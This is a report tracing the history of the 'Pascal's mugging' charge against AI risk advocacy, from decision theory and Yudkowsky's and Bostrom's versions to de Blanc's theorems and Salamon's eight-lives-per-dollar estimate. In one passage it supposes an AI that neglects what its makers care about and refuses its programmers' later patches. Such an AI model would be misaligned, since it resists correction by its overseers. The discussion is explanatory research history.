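# The History of the "Pascal's Mugging" Charge Against AI Risk Advocacy

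## What is a Pascal's mugging, and what does it mean to accuse someone of one?

A Pascal's mugging is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger makes an incredible promise or threat and asks for a small payment. He is almost certainly lying, but the stakes he names are so large that, on the usual way of weighing risks, even the slight chance that he is honest makes paying the better choice. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retold the story as a short dialogue.

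Within a few years, critics were also using the name as an accusation, saying that people who ask for money or laws to prevent an AI catastrophe are doing what the mugger does. This accusation ("the charge" in this report) has never had a single meaning, and much of the dispute over it comes from people answering claims their critics did not make.

### Expected value and utility functions

Suppose a game costs $1 to play and pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The player ends up $2 ahead or $1 behind, each with probability one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* uses this game to explain expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The game's expected value is (2 × ½) − (1 × ½), or 50 cents. Not playing is worth zero, so anyone who goes by expected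 value plays.

Few people object to that rule for coins, but it becomes harder to accept as the odds lengthen. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen compares a charity that saves one life for certain with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten lives in expectation, so it is better by that rule, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. The expectation stays at ten lives each time the probability is divided by ten and the number of lives is multiplied by ten, so even a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people beats saving one life for certain.

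Dollars and lives stand in for whatever a person cares about. Decision theorists generalise with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The function is bounded if these numbers have an upper limit and unbounded if they don't. For example, a donor might value saving one life at 1 and no outcome at more than a million. A one-in-a-billion chance would then never be worth more to her than a thousandth of a life, however much she is promised.

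Some people respond by adopting a bounded utility function, which caps how much any outcome can count. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025), an essay on the web forum LessWrong, recommends this, arguing that anyone can extract free money from an agent who gives in to muggings. But under a bounded function, saving another million people counts for next to nothing past some point. Kosonen also warns that a very high cap leaves much of the problem, because the capped prize may still be big enough to outweigh a tiny probability.

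It is also not obvious where the reasoning goes wrong. In a case by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which Kosonen retells, the devil visits someone with one year left to live. He offers ten happy years instead, at a 0.1% risk of immediate death. Then he offers a hundred years for roughly another 0.1% risk. Every trade looks excellent. But after about 50,000 trades, the person has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of an unimaginably long life, and predictably dies soon afterwards.

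### From Pascal's wager to the mugging

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, left the most famous argument of this shape in the unfinished notes that became his *Pensées*. He did not try to prove that God exists. He argued that believing is the better bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the bet out as a table, in which the finite entries can be any ordinary numbers:

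| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | infinite reward | a finite value |
| Wager against God | a finite value | a finite value |

Let *p* be the probability that God exists. Wagering for God has an expected value of *p* × ∞ plus something finite, which is infinite for any *p* above zero. Wagering against God has a finite expected value. Wagering for God is therefore the better choice whether *p* is one half or one in a trillion, and evidence against God cannot change this unless it reduces *p* to zero.

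One standard objection to Pascal's wager is that an infinite reward erases the difference between wagering and not wagering. If wagering for God has infinite expected value, so does tossing a coin and wagering for God only on heads, because half of infinity is still infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same is true of ignoring the question and going out for a hamburger, since the person eating it has some small chance of ending up a believer anyway. Every option then has the same expected value, so the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another.

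The other standard objection to Pascal's wager is that rival gods could each promise an infinite reward for conduct that another punishes. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way, and one can also imagine a god who admits only atheists to heaven. Some defenders of Pascal reply that certain gods are more likely than others and that we should choose between them by probability. But then the believer has to weigh evidence about gods, which Pascal had hoped to avoid.

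Pascal's mugging is a version of Pascal's wager with finite stakes. Instead of heaven, the victim is presented with a stranger's incredible promise or threat, and expected value favors giving in because the stakes grow faster than their probability shrinks. Yudkowsky's stranger threatens to kill more people than anyone could write down unless he gets five dollars. Bostrom's stranger offers a vast number of happy days in exchange for a wallet and insists that his powers are "strictly finite".

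Finite stakes weaken both objections to the wager. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay is now worth only half as much as paying, so the options no longer tie. Opposite possibilities help the victim only if they cancel almost perfectly. Yudkowsky wrote that infinities are all the same size, so it is easy to argue that they cancel, whereas large finite amounts tend to leave a remainder. Suppose 10⁴⁰ lives are at stake, the chance that paying saves them is 1 in 10²⁰, and the chance that paying dooms them is a tenth smaller. The gap between the two chances is 1 in 10²¹, so paying saves an expected 10¹⁹ lives. Opposing gods may not cancel exactly either. *Where Does Pascal’s Wager Fail?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, questions whether a world with billions of Christians is exactly as probable under an anti-Christian god as under the Christian one.

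The mugging works only if Pascal's utility function is unbounded, or at least has a very high cap, and his doubts grow more slowly than the mugger's promises. If he becomes ten times more sceptical each time the mugger adds a zero to the promised reward, the offer's expected value never rises.

### The organisations and movements in the dispute

AI risk advocacy is public argument and fundraising for work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. An early center for it was the Singularity Institute, a charity that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2009 he also started LessWrong as a place to discuss human reasoning and, before long, AI. GiveWell, founded in 2007, investigates charities and recommends those with the strongest evidence of doing good.

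Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how their money and careers can do the most good. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, so they are particularly interested in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. If trillions of people might live later, even a slight cut in such a risk has an enormous expected value. Multiplying a small change in probability by so many lives reminds critics of the man in the alley.

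### Four versions of the charge

Pascal's encounter with the mugger combines several faults. The story is absurd, Pascal makes up his probability on the spot, handing over his wallet will almost certainly achieve nothing, and the mugger answers every doubt by promising a larger payoff. An appeal for work on AI risk can have one of these faults without the others, so critics who call it a Pascal's mugging may have quite different complaints.

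In the tiny-probability version of the charge, which is the most literal, AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely and seems important only because the stakes are so large. For example, a critic might say that advocates want money to prevent a one-in-a-billion catastrophe just because more than a billion people might be born in the future. This is a factual claim about AI, and anyone who makes it should give a reason for thinking the probability is so low. It also conflicts with what many people in the field now say. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher.

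The ungrounded-number version of the charge holds that the probabilities given for AI catastrophe, large or small, rest on no adequate evidence. The debate about Pascal's wager contains a precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that putting any number on God's existence, even one half, means feigning evidence one lacks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the underlying complaint about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), and call the practice "pseudo-quantification". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) agrees with them on the narrow point that nobody has a scientific way to determine the odds. The programmer Bram Cohen makes an argument similar to the rival-gods objection in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*. He calls the predictions of doom rank speculation and says that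 opposite stories are just as plausible, such as one in which AI brings utopia and people ought to hurry to build it.

Someone may also accept the estimated risk of catastrophe but object that one person or donation has a negligible chance of averting it, however large the risk is. This is the small-difference version of the charge. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) presents this worry as a dialogue. The mugger, who wants a pint, needs no magic powers because he relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. The resulting sums can look just as wild as those involving magic. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mocks people who multiply septillions of future beings by a one-in-a-sextillion chance of a good influence on the future. With 10²⁴ beings and a chance of 1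 in 10²¹, the product is a thousand.

In the pressure version, critics accuse advocates of invoking vast stakes to end discussion of the evidence, for example by asking, "With every future generation in the balance, how can you sit there asking for proof?" An advocate could deserve this rebuke even with a high and well-supported estimate of the risk, since the fault lies in refusing to discuss it. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky complained that people had come to use his phrase for the feeling of being mugged by any high-stakes charitable appeal, whether or not the probability was supposed to be low.

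Answering one of these complaints may not answer another. An advocate who replies that the risk is 10%, for example, hasn't answered the small-difference version. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion dollars of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, and that each dollar gets an equal share of the credit. A $100 gift then has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting the catastrophe. If the starting risk were 50% and the billion dollars still cut it by one percentage point, the gift's chance of making the difference would be the same. Elliott Thornley (2026) makes this point in the title of *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, where p(doom) means someone's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. He thinks, however, that individuals do have a large enough chance of making a difference to escape the charge.

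The mismatch also happens in the other direction. A researcher who shows that her work would matter a great deal if dangerous AI were coming has not answered someone who thinks it isn't coming. A lower estimate doesn't answer the ungrounded-number version, because a critic who distrusts 10% for lack of evidence has the same reason to distrust 0.01%, even when a sceptic supplies that figure. This makes it awkward to argue the ungrounded-number and tiny-probability versions together, since someone who says that nobody can know the odds can't easily add that they are a billion to one against.

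## What problem was the thought experiment invented to show?

Yudkowsky devised the mugging as a problem about programming an AI. In the summer of 2006 he discussed a variant of it with Nick Hay, Marcello Herreshoff and Peter de Blanc, who later proved a theorem on the subject. More than a year later he still had no satisfying answer, so on 19 October 2007 he published *Pascal's Mugging* on the blog Overcoming Bias and invited any analytic philosophers reading it to try to solve the problem.

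### An AI that would pay

The stranger in the post says that unless he gets five dollars, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people (the arrows are a notation for enormous numbers). In the film *The Matrix*, people unknowingly live in a computer simulation, so he is claiming that our universe is also a simulation and that he can use the computer that runs it.

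Most people would laugh and assume, as Yudkowsky put it, that the mugger is "just a philosopher out for a fast buck". Yudkowsky wasn't confident that an AI would do the same. A human servant can notice that an instruction is ridiculous, but a computer chip doesn't review its code and correct the unreasonable parts. An AI programmed to multiply stakes by probabilities and act on the result would do exactly that. If someone tried the mugging on it as a joke, the whole Earth would be negligible in its calculations compared with a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

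The AI wouldn't need a mugger to run into this problem. One commenter pointed out that people can mug themselves by wondering whether an ordinary act of theirs decides the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 people in another universe. An AI with this flaw might neglect everything its makers care about while it attended to such possibilities.

Yudkowsky wanted a better repair than the obvious one, a rule that tells the AI to ignore such threats. A patch like that covers only the problems its programmers have thought of, and an AI that has become more powerful than they are may refuse the next patch. But a principled repair requires knowing what the mistake is, and he didn't know. He suggested that his own reluctance to pay might come from an instinct to resist arguments that anyone could make, or from ignoring very small probabilities. He was more confident that paying was wrong than he was in any theory of rationality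 that recommended it. In 2007 the name "Pascal's mugging" therefore referred to an unsolved problem, though critics who later used it as an accusation treated it as a known fallacy.

The post doesn't mention donors, charities or the odds of an AI catastrophe. The closest thing is a joke in the comments. One reader had suggested that paying would make perfect sense to a true altruist, and Yudkowsky asked whether anyone would like to mug him. Someone replied that unless he gave $5 to the Singularity Institute, a stranger in China would die of a heart attack because safe AI had come too late. A later reply objected that this wasn't a proper mugging, which is right, because one death is not a vast stake.

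### How the threat outgrows its improbability

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that judges hypotheses by a workable approximation to Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Each hypothesis is a computer program that would produce the AI's observations. The hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest such program. The Solomonoff prior gives the hypothesis a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ before any evidence comes in, so a 10-bit hypothesis starts at roughly 1 in 1,000, and each additional bit halves that probability.

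Only the length of the program matters to *K*. It makes no difference how long the program runs or how much memory it uses, and a very short program can produce a very large number. Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation is a compact way to write some of them. A single arrow is ordinary exponentiation, and each additional arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
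- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high

The mugger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, has four arrows. The known universe doesn't have enough atoms to write out even the three-arrow number, 3↑↑↑3, in ordinary digits. Yet a program that computes 3↑↑↑↑3 needs only the rule for the arrows, the number three and a count of the arrows.

Invented figures can illustrate the effect on the AI's calculation. Suppose the story about magic powers takes 1,000 bits to describe. Its probability, *p*, is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Suppose also that each extra arrow in the threat adds ten bits to the description, which cuts the probability by a factor of 1,024.

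| People threatened | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3, or 27 | *p* | 27 × *p* |
| 3↑↑3, or about 7.6 trillion | *p* ÷ 1,024 | about 7.4 billion × *p* |
| 3↑↑↑3 | *p* ÷ 1,048,576 | too large to write out |

The second arrow makes the threat about a thousand times less likely and 282 billion times bigger. With a *p* this small, the AI can still ignore it. The third arrow makes the threat too big to ignore, because it now involves a tower of 7.6 trillion threes. A tower of only four threes is already a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by a probability of 1 in 10³⁰⁷ removes only about 307 of them.

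Yudkowsky granted that "magic powers" is a much more complicated idea than the two words suggest. The hypothesis has to include an outer world with room for arbitrarily large computations and a mugger who is in touch with somebody there, so its probability is far lower than one might naively guess. But he also considered a fraction written as a decimal point, as many zeros as there are characters in the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

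The problem comes from the few very large numbers that have short descriptions. The only way to specify most numbers is more or less to write them out, which takes about log₂*N* bits for a number *N*. The prior then gives a threat against *N* people a probability of roughly 1/*N*, so the expected deaths stay about the same however large *N* gets. But 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few dozen bits to specify, so a threat against that many people gets a far higher probability than 1/*N*. The prior's probabilities can still sum to no more than one because such numbers are rare, and nearly all others of that size get almost no probability.

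### What the first readers proposed

Several commenters thought that the possibilities cancel out. The mugger might kill the people even if he gets his money, or spare them if he doesn't, and typing "QWERTYUIOP" could just as well doom or save a multitude somewhere. Yudkowsky replied that the AI has to calculate these probabilities, and nothing guarantees that they will be exactly equal, partly because the two stories are different programs. With stakes this large, even a tiny difference would determine what the AI does. Other readers added that the mugger's words must be at least weak evidence for what he says. One asked what would happen if he had made smaller threats before and had always kept his word.

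Another reader objected that Yudkowsky had chosen 3↑↑↑↑3 arbitrarily, and that one could just as arbitrarily choose a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky replied that under Solomonoff induction nobody can choose a probability to suit the occasion, and that in general a disaster doesn't become less likely by being worse. The first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. It would have been foolish to skip the calculation on the assumption that so many deaths must be improbable, because the number of people at risk doesn't affect the physics. Yudkowsky's reply is relevant to the later dispute about AI because it separates the size of a catastrophe from the evidence for it.

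A few commenters were willing to pay the mugger. One thought that if a trustworthy AI had taken everything into account, including how paying encourages other muggers, and still favored handing over the money, we should go along with it.

#### Changing what counts as good

Several commenters favored a bounded utility function. One of them, Neel Krishnaswami, cited a 1999 result by the philosopher Vann McGee. McGee showed that an agent with an unbounded utility function who thinks infinitely many states of the world are possible will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that each seem attractive to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Krishnaswami argued that a bound has no downside, because one can replace any non-negative utility function *f* with *f*/(*f* + 1), which never reaches 1 and ranks all outcomes in the same order.

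Although the replacement keeps the ranking of certain outcomes, it has the drawback of changing the ranking of gambles. For example, a 1% chance of an outcome worth 1,000, with nothing otherwise, is worth 10 on the original scale, ten times as much as a certain outcome worth 1. On the new scale, the gamble is worth about 0.01 and the certain outcome is worth ½. If someone really did think the big prize was a thousand times as good, her choices under the new utility function would no longer reflect that.

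When a commenter remarked that killing 3↑↑↑↑↑3 puppies doesn't feel much worse than killing 3↑↑↑↑3, Yudkowsky dismissed the remark with a mock prize for "Scope Insensitivity", people's tendency not to care more when there are more victims.

Other proposals changed the way the AI counts people. Michael Vassar suggested that any number of identical lives should count as one, and there can't be 3↑↑↑↑3 distinct human beings. But the mugger can get around this by threatening a quantity of badness instead of a number of deaths. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, wanted to give each person a weight that shrinks with the amount of information needed to pick that person out of the universe. The weights of all the people in a simulated world then can't add up to more than the world's own prior probability. Yudkowsky asked whether his life would become more valuable if he put a huge arrow in orbit pointing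 at him. Dai conceded that it would, though the arrow would raise the value of everyone near him by almost the same factor.

#### Changing the probabilities

Yudkowsky had raised the idea of a probability penalty for hypotheses that take a lot of time or memory to compute. Simulating 3↑↑↑↑3 people takes so much of both that the threat would become absurdly improbable. He called this "a hack that solves the problem" and doubted that it was true. A real galaxy takes far more computing than a picture of one, so an AI with this penalty might conclude that the stars are lights on a painted backdrop. It might even conclude that the universe is a rough simulation of its own mind, since that takes much less computing than real quantum physics.

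The economist Robin Hanson made the proposal that lasted longest. He suggested assuming that the fate of worlds with many victims has "a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect", rather than assuming that such worlds are improbable. Yudkowsky at first took this for another arbitrary penalty, but he answered "Aha!" when Vassar repeated the point and said it was fairly easy to prove.

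The reasoning is that people can't all have sole control over one another's existence. In a world of *N* people where one person's choice decides everybody else's fate, only one in *N* has that control. Let *q* be the probability that the mugger's story describes a real world of this kind. The chance that you are the one who decides is then *q*/*N*. With *N* lives at stake, the expected number you save by paying is *q*/*N* × *N*, or *q*. If *q* is one in a quadrillion, paying saves an expected quadrillionth of a life, however many arrows the mugger adds. Dividing by *N* in this way is called the leverage penalty. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal’s Mugging* expresses it as a chance of roughly 1 in 10ⁿ that someone will have the power to affect 10ⁿ people.

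Vassar then found a case the penalty doesn't cover. The mugger could threaten to create a factory farm outside our universe with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. The penalty assumes that you might have been any of the people involved, but you can tell that you aren't a pig. Another commenter imagined a single gigantic mind whose death would be as bad as 3↑↑↑↑3 human deaths. The penalty works only if you count the same things when you add up the harm as when you ask who you might have been.

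Hanson's penalty also conflicts with Solomonoff induction. One commenter had the mugger promise that every simulated victim would know that he was a victim and had no power over anything. Anyone who lacks this knowledge can then be sure he isn't a victim. The scenario takes far fewer than 10⁵⁰ bits to describe, so the Solomonoff prior gives it a probability above 1 in 2^(10⁵⁰), which is tiny but still far too large to offset 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths. Keeping the penalty therefore requires changing the prior. Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's idea felt right as a starting point but was not yet a formal answer, and he worked through its consequences in *Pascal's Muggle* in 2013.

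### De Blanc's theorems

Two months after the post, de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that the expected values of an agent of this type don't exist, which is a worse problem than gullibility.

His agent faces an environment that takes in a whole number and returns another. The agent has tried some inputs and wants to know what a new one is worth. Three assumptions do the work:

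- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results so far.
- These probabilities have a computable floor. One can write a program that, given any rule on the list, returns a positive number no greater than that rule's probability.
- The agent's utility function assigns values of unlimited size to the outputs, and some computable function that is itself unbounded stays below the size of those values.

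An expected value over infinitely many hypotheses is an infinite sum. Some infinite sums have a definite total, such as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which equals 1. A sum has no definite total if infinitely many of its terms are of size 1 or more, and de Blanc showed that this is true of the expected values he studied.

Every computer program can be given a number and run on the new input. *B*(*x*) is the largest output that any program numbered up to *x* returns. *B* is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó described in 1962, and it grows so fast that no program can compute it. For any computable function *f*, *B*(*x*) is larger than *f*(*x*) for infinitely many values of *x*.

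De Blanc turns each program on the list that returns an answer for the new input into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has seen, and under it the new input produces an outcome whose value is at least as large as the program's answer. Some of these hypotheses have values that grow as fast as *B*. Their probabilities can't shrink fast enough to offset this, because they have a computable lower bound, and *B* exceeds the reciprocal of any such bound infinitely often. Each time it does, value multiplied by probability is at least 1 in size.

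So the sum never converges. For a computable utility function, expected values converge if and only if the function is bounded. More evidence doesn't help, since any finite set of observations leaves infinitely many of the troublesome hypotheses open. Yudkowsky's AI would have had a reason to hand over the five dollars, but de Blanc's agent has no way to rank paying, refusing, or any other action.

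The agent in the 2007 paper asks its environment one question at a time. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the argument to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, following a policy that fixes what it does after every possible history. The utility function applies to the agent's entire infinite sequence of perceptions. The prior again gives some probability to every computable environment. For example, it could give program number *i* in a programming language a weight of 2⁻ⁱ, scaled so that the weights add up to one. If utility has no upper limit (and a program can find perceptions that guarantee ever higher values), the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

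De Blanc was frank about the weakest assumption. A utility function over perceptions is like a man who cares about his perception of his family and friends and not about the people themselves. He saw four ways out:

- Let the utility function depend on something besides perceptions. The theorem then doesn't apply, and whether expected utility converges depends on the function.
- Choose a utility function that no program can compute. If the value of a sequence of perceptions is its Kolmogorov complexity, for example, utility is unbounded and yet every policy has a finite expected utility.
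- Stop considering some of the computable environments.
- Use a bounded utility function, which he thought might be the simplest approach.

An AI that drops an environment by giving it a probability of zero couldn't discover that it was living there, because no observation can raise a probability of zero. The paper doesn't discuss this drawback.

Both of de Blanc's papers mention AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an AI that uses a Solomonoff-style prior and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Researchers are still working out which utility functions such an agent can have. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one under which an agent should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step, so no policy is best even though every policy has a definite value. The paper guarantees a best policy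 by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the far future can change the total only slightly.

### Bostrom's promise and Baumann's reply

In the 2007 comment thread, Bostrom recommended his own paper on infinite ethics. His dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* appeared in the philosophy journal *Analysis* in July 2009, and he credits Yudkowsky with the name in a footnote. The dialogue does not mention AI or a Solomonoff prior. Its victim is Pascal himself, in a dark alley with 10 livres in his wallet.

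The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will bring back double the money tomorrow, or ten times as much. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep such a promise at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger replies that 2,000 times the money would then be a bargain. Pascal objects that there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance of a stranger returning with 100 livres, but 20,000 livres is much less likely, and he doubts that the man has that much money.

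The mugger then offers days of happy life instead of money. He has learned that Pascal maximizes expected utility and has an unbounded utility function that counts days of happy life, so 2,000 days are worth exactly twice as much as 1,000. The mugger says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and can supply any finite number of these days by magic. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a quadrillion. When asked, he gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, or 1 in 10¹⁶, that the mugger has these powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant.

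Pascal values his 10 livres at one happy day, which the two men call 1 util. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal fair, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 1, but the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected payoff is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 utils. Subtracting the one Pascal gives up leaves a gain of 99, which the mugger calls "nearly 100". He adds that the foreign currency will also help some orphans in the Seventh Dimension. Pascal admits that he can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

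Bostrom's numbers are tiny next to Yudkowsky's. A quadrillion has 16 digits, and Bostrom needs no up-arrows because his Pascal volunteers a probability and then sticks to it. This makes the puzzle much easier to follow and also makes it about people. Yudkowsky assumed that a person would dismiss the mugger and asked whether a machine would. In Bostrom's version, an intelligent man gives up his money after careful calculation, which is much closer to what critics would later say about donors.

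The switch from a threat to a promise also matters. One reply to Yudkowsky's mugger is that giving in to threats encourages more of them, while nobody has a reason to threaten a victim known never to pay. This reply doesn't apply as well to promises, since someone who turns down an honest one loses the reward. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post from 2010, makes a similar point, arguing that Bostrom's version is harder to solve because it depends on what Pascal should believe.

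*Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009), which *Analysis* printed directly after the dialogue, answers it by comparing the mugging to a game. In what Baumann calls the Very Simple Game, two players each name a number and the higher number wins, so no sensible player agrees to go first. In his next game, you name *n*, I name *m*, and I win if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. That happens exactly when *m* is greater than *n*, so the two games are equivalent. Pascal plays the second game when he names a probability of 1 in *n* and the mugger then names a reward of *m* days, which guarantees that the mugger wins because he goes second.

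*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* rejects a solution it attributes to Baumann, in which Pascal avoids losing by refusing to say how likely the promise is until he has heard it, then giving a lower probability for a bigger reward. Pascal had done this earlier, when the mugger was offering livres. A man who promises 20,000 livres has to have 20,000 livres, and that is rarer than having 100. But the same magic that provides a thousand happy days can provide a quadrillion, so Pascal has to judge whether the mugger has the power, and the size of the promise gives him little evidence about that.

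Pascal could reasonably think that an Operator with limited powers is likelier than one with unlimited powers, in which case the probability falls for a while as the promises grow. But suppose he keeps even a minute probability, *r*, that the mugger can and will deliver any finite amount. The chance of receiving *N* days is then never below *r*, and the mugger need only promise more than 1/*r* days to make the wallet worth giving up. Baumann's answer protects Pascal against every offer only if *r* is zero and Pascal's belief in each promise shrinks at least as fast as the promise grows. A person can decide to reason that way, but an AI that runs on the Solomonoff prior can't, because its probabilities shrink far too slowly for numbers like 3↑↑↑↑3.

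## Who first turned the idea against work on AI risk?

It is unclear who came first. The earliest candidate is a pseudonymous LessWrong comment, probably from November 2010, about an essay criticising the Singularity Institute. Someone may well have made the same complaint earlier on a mailing list or in conversation. In the 2007 comment thread, a reader had already joked about mugging people on the institute's behalf. Yudkowsky published the first rebuttal in March 2009, before anyone is known to have accused the institute in earnest.

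### A rebuttal about cryonics and physics

Yudkowsky's *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* grew out of a lunch conversation. He had said that physics as we know it rules out an infinite future, since a finite amount of matter can do only so much computing and the universe is expanding too fast for anyone to collect more. But he added that physicists could be wrong, and that if an infinite future is possible, a species that cuts itself off from it makes a mistake that outweighs all its finite ones. Someone at the table asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager.

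He had heard the same question about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. One person says that cryonics could bring a thousand more years of life, and another says "Pascal's wager". Yudkowsky thought the second person was reasoning in four steps:

1. Cryonics offers an enormous payoff.
2. The case for it would therefore hold up even at a tiny probability.
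3. The probability is therefore tiny.
4. So there is no reason to think about it.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. A $1 ticket for a $10 million prize is a good buy at odds of a million to one, but that doesn't show the odds are that long, and they might be even.

Yudkowsky thought Pascal's wager fails because the Christian God is fantastically improbable and rival gods are no less likely. He argued that neither problem affected his own examples. Many simple sets of physical laws would let a computer run forever, so an infinite future isn't an arbitrary possibility chosen for its payoff. Ordinary neuroscience implies that cryonics would work, provided that the brain stores memories the way scientists think it does and the cryonics companies survive. A patient might wake up in a dystopia that won't let him die, but Yudkowsky thought this too exotic to cancel the hope of a good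 outcome.

One reader accused him of a "Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy Fallacy". The person at lunch had only asked a fair question. An advocate who mentions a thousand extra years without giving a probability or considering what could go wrong makes the same omissions that Pascal's critics complain about. Asking about the physics example was especially understandable, since its payoff was infinite, like Pascal's.

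Neither example concerns AI, and Yudkowsky wasn't defending the institute. He added that the wager remains a serious problem for anyone who uses a prior based on Kolmogorov complexity. But he had already made the argument he would later use to defend AI risk work, that something is a Pascal's wager because of its low probability rather than its large payoff.

### Eight lives per dollar

Seven months later, the institute presented a calculation that its critics could argue about. According to the programme in *Singularity Summit 2009*, Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, gave the first and last talks at its New York conference on 3 and 4 October.

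In the first talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon argued that machines able to design smarter machines could improve very quickly, because people can copy and edit software far faster than they can train a human being. She also argued that almost any goal would give such a system a better use for our atoms than keeping us alive. She thought people could avoid this by designing the first such machine with the right goals, but she expected that to be difficult.

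Her closing talk was "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation". She urged her audience to write down estimates even when they knew little about a subject, because every decision depends on estimates anyway and other people can correct the ones they see. She then wrote down her own estimates for AI. Yudkowsky later copied the figures from her slide into a LessWrong comment, *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*.

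| Step | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds advanced AI | 80% | 80% |
| Without safeguards, it kills us | 80% | 64% |
| We manage to create safeguards | 40% | 25.6% |
| Current work is the reason we manage | 30% | 7.68% |

Salamon gave the result as 7%, which was the chance that current work would save the world. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered the conference live, guessed that she meant a 7% chance of the world ending. On her figures, the chance of catastrophe is 64% × 60%, or about 38%, if AI kills us whenever it is dangerous and we have no safeguards.

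With about 7 billion people alive, a 7% chance of saving everyone amounts to 490 million expected lives saved, not counting future generations. Salamon told the audience that $100 of funding would save about 800 lives, as would half a day of someone's time. The funding figure works out to eight lives per dollar, which is roughly 490 million lives divided by $60 million.

Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the 30%. Nobody can raise either of the 80% figures by more than a quarter, and a moderate sceptic might halve them. The 30% could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, because it compares our future with one in which a handful of people never did their work. A critic who replied to Yudkowsky's comment argued that, for the calculation to justify a donation, a donor must be 30% confident of having picked an organisation whose work decides whether humanity survives. The critic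 thought this should be very improbable for a group with no impressive achievements elsewhere, whereas Yudkowsky thought 30% was arguably too low.

If the critic is right and the true figure is 0.03%, the chance that current work saves the world falls to about 1 in 13,000, but saving a life still costs only about $125. In 2009 GiveWell expected VillageReach, a health charity it favored, to save lives for under $1,000 each. So even if a donor cut Salamon's most doubtful number a thousandfold, the institute would still seem to save lives cheaply. Her own probability was far too high to count as Pascalian, but her conclusion would still have followed from one much closer to that range.

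She warned the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but also said that she had discussed it with many people and that "the bargain seems robust", even if a slower transition to advanced AI made it ten times worse. Years later she wrote that the question now seemed more complicated, that her estimate of a donation's impact was lower "though still high", and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

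People also disputed whose work the number described. In 2013 the blogger Alexander Kruel presented it as eight lives per dollar given to MIRI, as the institute was by then called. A defender objected that Salamon had estimated the value of making AI go well, and MIRI was studying only one way to do that. The distinction is reasonable, but The New Atlantis reported that she had ended by asking people to fund the institute.

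The figure reached potential donors. When the institute held a fundraising drive in 2011, one reader said he would give it his money if the claim of eight lives per dollar was true. Another thought a back-of-the-envelope calculation with such a result was probably wrong.

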